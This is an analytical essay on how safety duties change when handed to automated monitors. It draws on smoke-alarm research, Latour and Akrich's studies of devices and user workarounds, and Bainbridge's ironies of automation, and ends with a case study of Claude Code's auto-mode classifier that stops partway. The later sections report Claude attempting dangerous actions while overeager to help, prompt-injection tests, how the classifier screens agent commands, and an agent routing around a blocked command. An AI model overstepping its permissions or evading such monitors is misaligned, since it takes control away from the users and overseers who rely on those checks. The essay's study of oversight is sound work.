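# How safety duties are handed to automated monitors and change in use

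## What an automated safety monitor is asked to do

An automated safety monitor is a device or program that watches a process and warns, blocks or stops it when a set condition holds. Examples include a smoke alarm, the interlock that keeps a factory press from closing while its guard is open, and software that screens the commands an AI system is about to run. In each case, someone with an obligation to keep others from harm has given part of that work to a machine. Sociologists of technology call the transfer of a task from a person to a technical object, or back again, delegation. The machine gets a task it can perform, such as sounding a horn at a certain density of smoke, and that task is never quite the same as its owner's original obligation. Anyone who relies on such devices therefore needs to ask when a duty survives the transfer.

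A safety duty is an obligation to prevent or report a harm, stated in terms of its purpose, such as waking the people in a burning house. A requirement is that duty written as something a system or person must do, in a form an inspector can check, such as having a working alarm in every bedroom. Meeting the requirement does not guarantee that the duty is fulfilled, since a child may sleep through a fire in a house that passed inspection. A monitor's threshold is the value at which it acts, and its coverage is the share of the relevant activity that reaches it. The alert is the signal it gives, and the response is what people or other machines then do.

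A monitor that only warns leaves more work for people than one that blocks. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" only for measures that prevent a failure before or during operation, and "oversight" for detecting failures, repairing them and setting policy. They count a system that flags anomalies to a human as oversight, and point out that such a warning prevents nothing unless somebody also has a means of control.

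### Six links in a household smoke alarm

The smoke alarm is a convenient case because the whole path from the duty to the people it protects fits inside one home, and researchers have measured most of it. The path has six steps: the duty, the written requirement, the sensor with its threshold, the place where someone installs it, the alert, and what people do when they hear it. The duty can change at any of these steps, even if no one repeals it.

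A smoke alarm's duty is to wake people in a fire. *Optimizing smoke alarm signals* (Smith, Kistamgari and Splaingard, 2020) cites earlier research that found death rates in home fires are three times higher during sleep. Using US fire records for 2012 to 2016, *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) puts the risk of dying in a reported fire 54% lower in homes with working alarms than in homes with no alarms or ones that did not work, though homes that keep an alarm working may well differ in other ways too. In use, this duty has mostly grown, since alarms also help prevent fires. In a 2010 poll that Ahrens cites, 22% of people whose alarm had sounded said its most recent warning was of something that could have become a fire. Ahrens remarks that smoke alarms traditionally count as fire protection rather than prevention, but that they do both for someone who has forgotten a pan on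 the stove.

In the United States, the written requirement usually comes from NFPA 72, the National Fire Protection Association's model fire alarm code, which is binding only where a government has adopted it. According to *UL Smoke Alarm Standards Required by 2025 NFPA Fire Alarm and Signaling* (2024), a notice from ULSE, the standards arm of the testing organisation UL, California and Ohio had adopted the 2022 edition by December 2024 and twenty-seven states had adopted the 2019 edition, with the 2025 edition about to take effect. The requirement can therefore differ between states even though the alarm's duty is the same. Homes also don't always have the alarms that codes require. Ahrens reports that codes had for many years called for mains-powered alarms with a backup battery in new homes, yet a 2011 housing survey found battery-only alarms in 30% of homes that were under five years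 old and had alarms.

A smoke alarm's photoelectric sensor registers light scattered by smoke particles, while an ionisation sensor registers a drop in a small electric current when smoke enters its chamber. Burning foam and frying bacon both produce smoke, so whoever sets the threshold has to balance late warnings against false ones. According to slides on the website of the manufacturer Honeywell, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran fires in a full-scale house and estimated how long people need to get out. The analysis used an 85% rate of successful escape across all scenarios as its measure. After weighing other factors, UL recommended a limit of 12% per foot, meaning that each foot of smoky air blocks 12% of the light. The duty to wake people was thus turned into a numerical limit that allows for some failed escapes.

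Cooking smoke leads some households to disable their alarms. Interviewers visited 1,060 households for the *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) commissioned. Of those with smoke alarms, 42% had heard one go off without a fire in the past year, and 77% of these blamed cooking. Taking the battery out leaves the alarm on the ceiling but stops it from working. ULSE, drawing on fire association research for 2018 to 2022, reports that 35% of the alarms that failed in reported home fires had missing or disconnected batteries.

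The number of those batteries removed because of cooking is less certain than ULSE implies when it calls nuisance alarms "often the reason". Only nine households in the CPSC survey said they had removed batteries, and they could give more than one reason. Six said the batteries no longer worked, and four said the alarm would not stop beeping or chirping, which is also how an alarm signals a low battery. Of twelve households that had disconnected an alarm, four called it a nuisance and five said it had stopped working. These counts are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that neglect is part of the cause.

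A smoke alarm's coverage depends on where it is installed. The rules in EC&M's *Smoke Alarm and Carbon Monoxide Detector Location Requirements*, from the electrical trade press, include an alarm in each sleeping room and another outside it, within 21 feet of the bedroom door. NFPA 72 also requires alarms to be at least 10 feet from a fixed cooker. If that would leave no room for an alarm, it allows models that have passed a cooking-smoke test to be 6 to 10 feet away. Ahrens advises households to move a noisy alarm away from the stove, but smoke from a kitchen fire must then travel farther to reach it. Closed doors can also keep smoke from reaching an alarm. In one set of tests that Ahrens reviews, so little smoke escaped that alarms in the hallway and adjacent rooms detected none. CPSC interviewers met 39 households that had had an accidental fire within the year. Eighteen of them had not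 heard their alarm, and most of those 18 said that too little smoke had reached it.

In many homes, the alert is a tone of about 3,200 hertz. Smith and colleagues played it to 150 adults aged 20 to 49 in deep sleep, at 85 decibels at the pillow, along with a lower tone and two recorded voices. Everyone except one man woke to the high tone, after a median of two seconds. In the group's earlier work with children aged 5 to 12, the median for the same tone was over 300 seconds, because at least half of the children were still asleep when the researchers ended the trial. A low tone woke children in a median of four seconds. An alarm with the high tone can therefore sound at the right moment, at the specified volume, and wake only the parents. The adults were also tested under favourable conditions, since they had passed a hearing test, had practised the escape and knew that an alarm would come.

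Volume also matters. One group whose work Ahrens describes recommends 75 decibels to wake people reliably. A closed lightweight door reduces the sound by 10 to 20 decibels, so a signal of 85 decibels outside a bedroom would be 65 to 75 decibels inside.

Occupants still have to respond to the alarm. In the 2010 poll, 63% of those whose alarm had sounded attributed the last occasion to normal cooking, smoking or steam, and 5% said it had alerted them to a real fire. After enough nuisance alarms, people may respond by opening a window instead of getting out. But the English fire statistics that Ahrens cites give only modest support to the fear that people then ignore real fires. Between 2013 and 2018, alarms operated but did not raise the alarm in 11 to 12% of reported dwelling fires, usually because someone had already noticed the fire. Occupants failed to respond in 13% of those cases, or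 about 1.5% of all reported dwelling fires. The statistics exclude unreported fires.

### The monitors that AI developers use

AI developers now hand comparable duties to software, partly because their systems have begun to act as well as answer. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) describes an agent as a system that uses tools, changes things outside itself, keeps context from one step to the next and pursues goals through a series of its own decisions. In one of its examples, a group of hospital agents prepares patients for discharge. The agents may read charts and compare medication lists unsupervised, and they may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but they may never sign a discharge order. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a monitor can read this text, called the chain of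 thought, as well as the actions.

The simplest monitors are classifiers, programs that sort a model's inputs and outputs into categories. They check a user's request before the model answers it, or the answer before the user receives it, and block anything that scores above a threshold for a category such as help with weapons. Other classifiers examine each command that an agent is about to run and allow it, block it or refer it to a person. Developers also use one model to review another's work, during or after a session, and flag conduct that a human should look at. Automated graders score a model's answers in safety tests, where a human grader would be too slow or too expensive, and their scores inform the decision about whether the model is fit for use.

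Some of these monitors cover the public's use of a model, and others cover internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models for its own work, which can start well before any release. A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra classes that model as the company's first to reach the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. The protections it lists include monitoring of agents' complete sessions, chains of thought included, and an evaluation that can block a model before internal use begins. A threshold in such a framework is looser than a smoke alarm's, because people decide from test results whether a model has reached it. Reaching it brings in further safeguards.

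The six links carry over fairly easily. A promise to monitor every session is a promise about coverage, and a flag is an alert that somebody has to read. The written requirement looks weakest compared with the household case, where the fire code has numbered editions. Arora and colleagues argue that decisions about what an agent may do on its own are commitments that belong in a specification, but that they sit inside prompts, tool definitions and runtime policies. Their proposal was worked out with two practitioners and has not yet been tried in a real project, so it cannot show how common the problem is. But where they are right, an engineer who tidies up a prompt may change a safety requirement and have no reason to notice.

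### Reinterpretation and revision

A requirement can change through revision, which alters its wording, or through reinterpretation, which is easily confused with revision but alters only what people think the requirement means.

The eighth edition of UL 217, the US product standard for smoke alarms, added a test in which frozen hamburger patties cook under an electric broiler at full power, 10 feet from the alarm. The alarm must stay silent until the smoke reaches a set density. Manufacturers must also show that their alarms respond to burning polyurethane foam. Cleary (2016) tried existing products against the new tests in *A Study on the Performance of Current Smoke Alarms*, and no model met them all. In 2019, Ahrens expected the change to bind manufacturers from 2020, but NIST gives 30 June 2024 as the date the edition took effect. One good reason for the revision was that new materials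 in the home had changed how houses burn. Until the new edition took effect, an alarm could comply with the standard and still be badly matched to the fires people were having.

Reinterpretation is harder to catch. The usual advice is to press a smoke alarm's test button at least once a month, but a third of US households with smoke alarms never do. When CPSC interviewers asked them why, 26% answered that the alarm goes off now and then anyway. Their reasoning is partly sound, since burnt toast that sets off the kitchen alarm does show that its sensor and horn work, but it doesn't test the alarm in the far bedroom. In AI policy, Manheim and Homewood find that regulators use the phrase "human oversight" just as loosely, without a settled meaning. The phrase can cover a person who approves decisions that a machine has in effect already made, and Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include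 a human merely to tick a box.

A new reading may also serve the duty better than the old one. Suppose a lease requires alarms "that will wake the occupants", and the landlord, after learning of the experiments with children, fits low-tone alarms in every bedroom. The wording of the lease is the same, but it now protects people its drafter had probably not thought about. Whether a revision or a reinterpretation is justified depends on what happens to the duty, but the two leave different evidence. Anyone can compare the old and new texts after a revision, while finding a reinterpretation requires looking at what people do. The CPSC interviewers did that by testing the alarms, and they found at least one faulty alarm in 16% of the households that believed all of theirs were working.

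## How a technical object comes to carry a duty

Much of the vocabulary for what happens when a device takes over part of a duty comes from actor-network theory, the approach of a group of sociologists at the Paris School of Mines. Their most familiar example is a door. Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, begins with a notice he saw one freezing February at La Villette, in Paris. The people who wrote it announced that the "groom", a French trade name for an automatic door-closer, was on strike, and begged people for God's sake to keep the door closed. Latour set out to explain how a task almost anyone can do had become a machine's job.

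### From porter to door-closer

The door at La Villette had to keep out the cold and the noise of the Paris ring road while still letting people through. Hinges make this nearly effortless as long as each visitor shuts the door afterwards, which many don't. The occupants could try to train every visitor, or they could hire a porter and train only him. But a porter costs money. He will often be away from the door if his employers give him other jobs, and nobody closes it if he falls asleep. Once a carpenter has hung the hinges, they need only occasional oil, but a porter needs continual supervision because he may fail the day after two reliable months.

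A spring can close the door in place of the porter. Latour suggests assessing this kind of delegation by imagining what people would have to do without the device. But a strong spring slams the door, so visitors have to go through quickly, without following one another closely, or it will hit them in the face. People who work in the building learn this, while strangers find out by being hit. A weaker spring would be gentler on visitors, but it would leave the door ajar. Latour calls the conduct that a device imposes on its users "prescription", a term he takes from his colleague Madeleine Akrich.

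A hydraulic closer stores the energy of each person's push and releases it slowly, which stops the door from slamming, but it needs a fairly strong push. Latour's grandmother and small nephews could not get in unaided. People carrying furniture or parcels also have trouble, because the door will not stay open, and Latour remarks that they are usually working-class or lower-middle-class employees. Some people wedge the door open with a foot.

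A porter would have held the door for all of them because he could see who was coming. The closer replaced only the part of his job that engineers knew how to automate. At La Villette, this was an inconvenience. On a fire door, the closer keeps the door shut to hold back smoke, so a wedge that helps someone with a parcel also removes the barrier. Designers can exclude people like this without noticing. Many children slept through the high smoke alarm tone in Smith and colleagues' tests, so the tone is in effect designed for adult sleepers.

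When the automatic door closer at La Villette broke down, the task of closing the door went back to the visitors, with only a handwritten notice to instruct them. The door was open when Latour walked past, so the notice was not enough that day. He suggests, half in jest, that people once closed doors out of habit, then needed notices to remind them, and got automatic closers only when they stopped heeding the notices. One open door is weak evidence for such a decline.

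### Programmes and anti-programmes

Users may resist a duty built into a device, as Latour's example of the seat belt shows. His car flashed a light and then sounded an alarm until he fastened his belt, and on one bad morning he held out for twenty seconds. He then imagines an interlock, in which engineers wire the belt to the ignition so that the car will not start until the driver has buckled up. He tells his garage to disconnect the sensor, and the engineers respond with a belt that straps the driver in when the door closes. Latour calls the engineers' aim that nobody drives without a belt a programme of action, and he calls the driver's evasions anti-programmes. He thinks studying the mechanism without the evasions is a mistake, like watching only half the court during a tennis match.

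The belt is also an example of translation, the restating of an aim in a new form. Latour traces it back to the instruction not to drive too fast. Since drivers won't obey that, safety engineers settle for a lesser aim, that someone who does drive too fast should at least survive. The belt turns this into not going through the windscreen. Latour calls the lesser aim more selfish. Pedestrians would have gained from the original instruction but get nothing from the belt. The belt does what its engineers meant it to do, but no one could find out whether a road was safe for pedestrians by counting belts.

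*Technology is Society Made Durable* (Latour 1991, in Law's collection *A Sociology of Monsters*) describes how a hotel manager gradually gets guests to leave their keys at the front desk when they go out. He first tells them to, then puts up a sign. Some guests comply, but keys keep disappearing. He then fastens a heavy metal weight to each key, and nearly everyone hands it in because it bulges in pockets and weighs down handbags. If a guest worked out how to break the ring between key and weight, the manager could switch to soldered rings. He could even post guards to search people at the door, but then he would probably lose the guests.

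Latour draws the story as a diagram with two axes. One axis shows the people and things that are part of the manager's programme, and the other shows the substitutions made to bring them in, such as replacing a spoken request with a sign or a sign with a weight. His rule is that the manager can't bring in more people or things without making further substitutions. The diagram only illustrates this idea, since he gives no counts of keys or guests.

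By the end, the order that guests follow is no longer the one the manager gave. In Latour's phrase, it "has been translated, not transmitted". The guests leave their keys to get rid of a nuisance, not to comply with a request. The claim that every transfer changes what is transferred is central to the approach. Latour (1999) complains in *On recalling ANT* that "network" has popularly come to mean the exact opposite, transport without deformation. Taken literally, the claim is too easy to satisfy, since any new way of getting people to comply changes their reasons for complying. The manager still gets the result he wanted, which is his keys at the desk. When a duty is transferred, the change matters only if it alters the result, as it did for the pedestrian.

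Latour also describes a manager who relies entirely on the weights. After putting up a few signs, he feels he has done enough and stops reminding guests. Guests then carry the keys and weights around the city, and no one knows any longer what the manager wants. In the successful version, he kept up the signs and reminders after adding the weights. The case is imaginary, but it describes a real temptation to install a device and stop telling people what it is for.

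A lock that Latour came across in Berlin has a subtler problem. Tenants kept forgetting to lock the street door behind them, so the city's locksmiths made a symmetrical key that can't be pulled out after unlocking. The tenant has to push it through the door and turn it again from the other side, which locks the door and releases the key. But the lock responds to the key whether or not the door is closed, so a tenant can make that last turn while the door is open. The bolt then sticks out and stops the door from closing, which leaves the house open to anyone.

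### Scripts, and a lighting kit that few could use

Akrich's chapter, "The De-Scription of Technical Objects", appeared alongside Latour's chapter on the door in Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992). In her account, designers have to guess who will use an object, with what skills and motives and in what surroundings, and they build those guesses into it. Akrich calls the result a script because, like a film script, it sets out parts for people to play and a space to play them in, though users don't have to take those parts. In de-scription, an observer works back from the object to the designers' guesses, mainly by watching where actual users differ from the ones the designers imagined.

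Akrich's main example is a solar lighting kit for poorer countries. The government agency behind it wanted to promote new energy sources and help French makers of solar cells create a market. The kit had a panel, a storage battery and a fluorescent lamp. It looked simple in Paris, but Akrich found that people in Africa could not adapt it to their rooms, because the wires came in fixed lengths with non-standard plugs. Nobody outside the capital sold the right tubes or the watertight batteries. The contractor who installed the kit forbade users to call a local electrician and said he would come twice a year instead. The only switch was on the lamp, which was normally out of reach.

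Each of these choices had a reason. Long wires reduce performance. Direct current avoids the need for a transformer, which would use up a good part of the power, but it has a positive and a negative pole, and the contractor feared that an electrician who knew only alternating current would connect them the wrong way round. The odd plugs and the missing wall switch were meant to stop people interfering with the kit. The designers wanted it to work under all circumstances because that counted in negotiations with their clients, the donor agency and the receiving government. The households took no part in those negotiations, and the user's role in the script was to sit under the lamp without touching the equipment.

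The kits also contained an automatic safeguard. Running the battery too low shortens its life, and overcharging it may let current leak back and ruin the solar cell. The designers could have supplied a meter and let people plan their own use, but they did not believe users would put the battery ahead of what they wanted that evening. A bigger system would have cost too much. They chose a regulator, which cuts off the household when the charge falls too low and isolates the panel when the charge rises too high. Its weak point was measurement, because there was no easy way to tell how much charge a battery held, and voltage gave only a rough indication.

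In French Polynesia, users felt that the regulator cut their current arbitrarily. When it went off while they were watching television, they telephoned the electrician. He grew tired of evening repairs and installed a fused circuit in parallel with the regulator, so that households could restore their current through the fuse and call him in the morning. The designers had used non-standard plugs to keep people from bypassing the regulator, but these did not stop the electrician. The regulator protected equipment rather than people, so it was not a safety monitor in the strict sense, but it worked like one, taking a rough reading and cutting the current automatically at a threshold.

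Akrich and Latour's glossary for the same book helps explain why designers don't see this sort of thing coming. While everything runs smoothly, there is no gap between what the design requires and what people do, so there is nothing to describe. The gap opens when something breaks, when the object moves to a foreign setting, when a historian reconstructs its past, or when somebody tests it. Steve Woolgar, a British sociologist, prints the transcript of one such test in *A Sociology of Monsters*. In February 1989, Ruth was trying to plug a printer into a computer. She could find no free socket that fitted and decided that she must be "extremely thick", until the woman running the trial checked and found that the connection was incompatible. A user alone at home might have gone on blaming herself, and the designers would not have learned of the problem.

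Sometimes the failure benefits the user, who then has even less reason to report it. In Ivory Coast, Akrich writes, a tap was enough to block the so-called Russian electricity meters and let a household use power without paying. The company could not tell from a blocked meter whether the cause was a fault or fraud, but it could compare the electricity it supplied with the electricity it billed. In Abobo, a suburb of Abidjan with 66,854 subscribers, the ratio of billed to supplied energy fell from 0.93 to 0.87 in a year. The ratio did not show whether illicit connections, corrupt employees or trafficking in meters were to blame. But it revealed a loss that the company could not have found by reading the meters one by one, because the calculation also required the amount of electricity supplied.

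### The case for counting objects

Latour argues from his examples that an account of social order that omits objects misses part of what holds that order together. He reasons that objects do work that people would otherwise have to do, and that some of this work enforces norms, as when a speed bump slows drivers who would have ignored a sign. Sociologists, he says, keep looking for social ties and moral rules strong enough to explain why people behave as well as they do, but the ones they find are too weak. He compares this to the missing mass that physicists look for in the universe.

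The first premise should say, more precisely, that objects do work that people would otherwise have to do or leave undone. Latour mentions students at a French management school who went on strike for five days to get a door-closer for their cafeteria. Presumably nobody had been reliably closing that door by hand. Smoke alarms are similar, since few households ever paid someone to stay up all night watching for fire. The second premise holds if "enforces" means only that the object produces the conduct. The norm behind a speed bump belongs to whoever laid it. With those changes the conclusion seems right, though fairly modest. An account of factory safety that covered the rules and staff but left out the guards on the machines would plainly be incomplete.

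Latour goes further and proposes to describe people and things in the same terms, using the word "actant" for anything that acts. He says he sees only actors, some human and some not, that exchange their properties. This does not follow from the two premises, because one can take the speed bump into account and still describe it and the driver in quite different terms.

*Epistemological chicken* (Collins and Yearley, 1992) criticised this part of the programme, specifically Latour's door-closer and a study by his colleague Michel Callon that described scallops in the same vocabulary as the fishermen and scientists who dealt with them. Harry Collins's own rule for the sociology of science, as quoted in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, was to treat the natural world "as though it did not affect our perception of it". Such a rule is meant to keep scientists' beliefs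 open to social explanation. A sociologist who includes scallops or springs in the explanation has to say what they did, which requires either doing the science or taking the experts' word. Collins and Yearley objected that this returns authority to the people whose claims the sociologist meant to examine.

Callon and Latour (1992), in *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, sum up the accusation against them as bringing back naturalism and technical determinism, and reply that their programme is the only way out of the quandary their critics have put themselves in. Latour's notes to the door-closer essay are less combative. He concedes that imagining a device away to see what it does has dangers, and says he uses the trick only to outline the idea, since the scripts are explicit in real cases like Akrich's. He also says he wants to follow how abilities are distributed between humans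 and things in each case, not assign them permanently to one or the other.

The charge of determinism looks weak against the lighting kit, where the designers tried to fix everything in advance and an electrician undid part of it with a fuse. The point about expertise is much harder to answer. Akrich could establish by fieldwork that users felt the cuts were arbitrary and that the electrician had bypassed the regulator, but someone would need test equipment to find out whether the batteries then wore out sooner. Similarly, with any monitor, an observer can find out that staff ignore an alarm, but cannot tell from that alone whether its threshold is wrong.

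One practical advantage of the common vocabulary is that it can describe a conflict without assuming intention. In Akrich and Latour's glossary, an anti-programme is a programme of action that conflicts with the one the analyst started from, intended or not. So if an AI agent finds a command blocked and reaches the same result by another route, an investigator can record the conflict without first deciding whether the agent was trying to evade anything. The investigator must still address intention and blame at some point, and a vocabulary that treats people and things alike doesn't help with that.

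### A bridge and the stories about it

If designers can build norms into objects, perhaps an observer can work out those norms from the objects. The political theorist Langdon Winner made this idea famous with an example in his essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980). As Akrich retells it, planners chose the height of the overpasses on a Long Island parkway so that buses could not pass under them. Black people relied on buses more than white people did, so the overpasses reserved the leisure areas beyond for white people. Akrich points out that the planners had to translate race into a type of vehicle and the vehicle into a height, and that the first step worked only because unequal incomes had already put cars out of many people's reach.

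Bernward Joerges, a German sociologist, disputed the story in "Do Politics Have Artefacts?" (1999). He argued that regulations already kept buses and other commercial traffic off the parkways, whatever the height of the bridges, and that there were other roads to the beaches. If he is right, a written rule excluded the buses and the bridges were at most a second barrier. Woolgar and Geoff Cooper went further that year in "Do Artefacts Have Ambivalence?", which treated the bridge story as an urban legend of the field. On their view, an object's effects depend on how people interpret it, including the academics who kept retelling the story, so an analyst cannot determine those effects from the object alone.

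Joerges's correction seriously damages Winner's example. It affects Akrich less, because her method is to go back and forth between designers and users and never infer a purpose from a shape. She also has a better example. When Ivory Coast's authorities extended the electricity network to villages, they first wanted a permanent division between private and public land, because the lines would run on public land. Village elders had until then allocated plots according to need. Now individual villagers had to obtain title to property, and the new system excluded the old collective forms of representation. The network was a means of political engineering, but the authorities still had to persuade the villages, and many villagers agreed partly because they expected better teachers and health services to follow. A researcher could infer little of this from the pylons without the record of those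 negotiations.

Woolgar and Cooper's claim is true of some objects but strained for others. Latour cites a 1988 newspaper report that cardboard policemen beside Danish roads had cut speeding by a third. A cardboard policeman slows only drivers who mistake it for a real one or are at least reminded of one. The Danish police evidently understood this, since they planned to replace the cardboard policemen with real officers from time to time. A note in Akrich's chapter describes an opposite case. In the late nineteenth century, the radical city council of Paris built metro tunnels too narrow for standard trains in order to exclude the private railway companies, which it did for seventy years. People may disagree about why the council did this, but standard trains were too wide for the tunnels however anyone interpreted them. A monitor that only warns is more like the cardboard policeman, while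 one that blocks is more like the tunnel.

### What to expect of a monitor

For someone installing a monitor, the account is most useful as a guide to where trouble will start. The monitor will work only if certain people do certain things, which its designers may have assumed without noticing. A classifier that refers an AI agent's doubtful commands to a person needs someone who is at their desk, has time to look and understands the command. If the monitor also gets in the way of work that people care about, they will look for a way round it, and the designers will probably add another layer of protection, with its own requirements and drawbacks. If managers rely on the monitor instead of explaining its purpose, it is likely to lose its influence on what people do. Most of these problems will be invisible while things run smoothly.

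These expectations concern what kind of trouble will arise, not how much. Latour calls the approach "a method and not a theory", and his account of Parisian drivers shows the limits of a method. He reports that they park across painted lines and kerbs but usually stop at red lights, even with no policeman in sight. He thinks they stop because they imagine collisions and police. That may be so, but drivers can also imagine a parking fine, and it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted which of the two devices they would respect.

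The account also cannot settle whether a change is for the better. Akrich and Latour's glossary states that what counts as a programme and what counts as an anti-programme depends on the chosen observer. In the view of the kit's designers, the electrician in French Polynesia had defeated a safeguard, but the households could say that he had repaired a bad one. Which view is right depends on what the regulator was cutting off. If it was stopping people from draining their batteries, the electrician's fuse gave them an evening's television but meant replacing the battery sooner, and it would matter a good deal who paid for that. If the rough voltage reading was tripping the regulator while the battery still had plenty of charge, he had corrected a fault. Akrich's chapter has no figures on how long the batteries lasted with or without the fuse.

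## Handing over the task and keeping the responsibility

A machine can take over the checking, but some person or company still has to answer for the result, which means explaining what went wrong, putting it right and sometimes standing trial. A voltage regulator, for example, can stop a household from draining its battery, but it can't pay for a new one. A night watchman watches the building and is held responsible if he falls asleep. When his employer replaces him with an alarm, the alarm takes over the watching, but somebody has to decide who is now responsible. Often it is the person who stays to monitor the alarm.

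### Watching a machine that seldom fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the job left to human operators in automated process plants and aircraft cockpits. It describes designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them. The operators keep whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and these may not form a sensible job. Mostly, the operators have to check that the automatic system is working and step in when it isn't.

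Taking over takes skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has only been watching may have become a novice again. They also have little sense of what the plant is doing when they take over. People who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to learn this, but an emergency doesn't allow for that. Operators also need more skill than usual, because they take over only when something is already wrong.

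Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

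Paying more attention would not solve the last problem Bainbridge described. If a company installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than people, nobody can check those decisions as the computer makes them. The operators can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable, using the same judgement the company thought inadequate. Bainbridge called this an impossible task.

Her paper relies on reasoning supported by some experiments, and it doesn't measure how much worse operators become. She did not conclude that people should keep all the work. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Operators who might have to step in would need regular practice, at the controls or on a simulator. The most successful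 systems, where operators rarely have to step in, might therefore need the most spending on training, though a manager looking for savings could easily miss the reason for it.

### Claude Code stops asking

Claude Code is a program that lets models made by the AI developer Anthropic write software, edit files and run commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked the user before running each command or changing a file. The user therefore had to check each action and, by approving it, took on a good share of the responsibility. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the number of requests led people to stop paying close attention. Users could avoid the prompts by running the program in an isolated environment, which takes effort to maintain, or by turning off the checks.

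Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a middle option, released as a research preview, in which a classifier approves or blocks commands in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user had already chosen another default. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. An update dated 22 October announced the same default for most Claude apps on those three plans.

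Auto mode allows actions that cannot alter anything, such as reading a file, without checking them. It also allows edits inside the user's project folder, because the user can review them later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which is itself a language model. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, which Anthropic has tuned to block when in doubt. Anything it flags gets a second pass, in which the model reasons in writing before it decides.

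The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. Its default instructions contain more than twenty rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on systems the user has not marked as trusted, or skip review on shared systems. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

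Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic measured its errors on material from its own staff. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions. Of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had really attempted while trying too eagerly to help, it missed 17%, which would be nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 were all actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. The classifier's first pass alone would have missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, and Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

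### Do people approve by habit?

Anthropic argues that, by default, the classifier should decide which commands to approve, because people approve them out of habit and the classifier catches more of the dangerous ones. In the August post, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of commands. That figure alone is weak evidence of habit, because a reviewer who made no mistakes would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic agrees that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It contrasts the approval rate with the 39% of Claude's plans that users reject. But users may reject a plan because they would do the work differently, while few people have a preference about a command that lists the files in a folder.

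Users' settings are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had reduced the number of prompts they saw, either by using that setting at some point or by turning off prompts for shell commands.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic, through a research vendor, recruited 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the experiment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers blocked 143 of them (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers or the classifier caught a command the other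 missed, and the remaining cells of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habit would produce such a decline. But Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers at each stage, and people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, which would make the decline look steeper than it was for any one person.

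Bainbridge's half-hour limit doesn't quite explain the result, since it applies to a display on which very little happens. Claude Code users have nearly the opposite problem, with dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Like her operators, though, they are looking for something rare.

### Does the classifier catch more?

In the experiment it did, by a wide margin. The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

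Anthropic commissioned and reported the study, and had an interest in the result. The company says that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more proposed code changes. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they lost nothing by approving a bad command. Someone whose own database was at stake might well look harder before agreeing to delete it. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and they caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. If real owners caught three times as many as the testers, they would still catch less than half as many as the classifier.

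Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence, because users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the harm. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in either mode.

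A third set of tests covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts, and none succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against those models, so the result is due mostly to the models and very little to the classifier.

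The claim seems well supported for ordinary users and obviously dangerous commands. It is less well supported for commands that look dangerous only to someone who knows the project, because an experiment with strangers in a test environment could hardly have included many of them.

### What the user's approval was for

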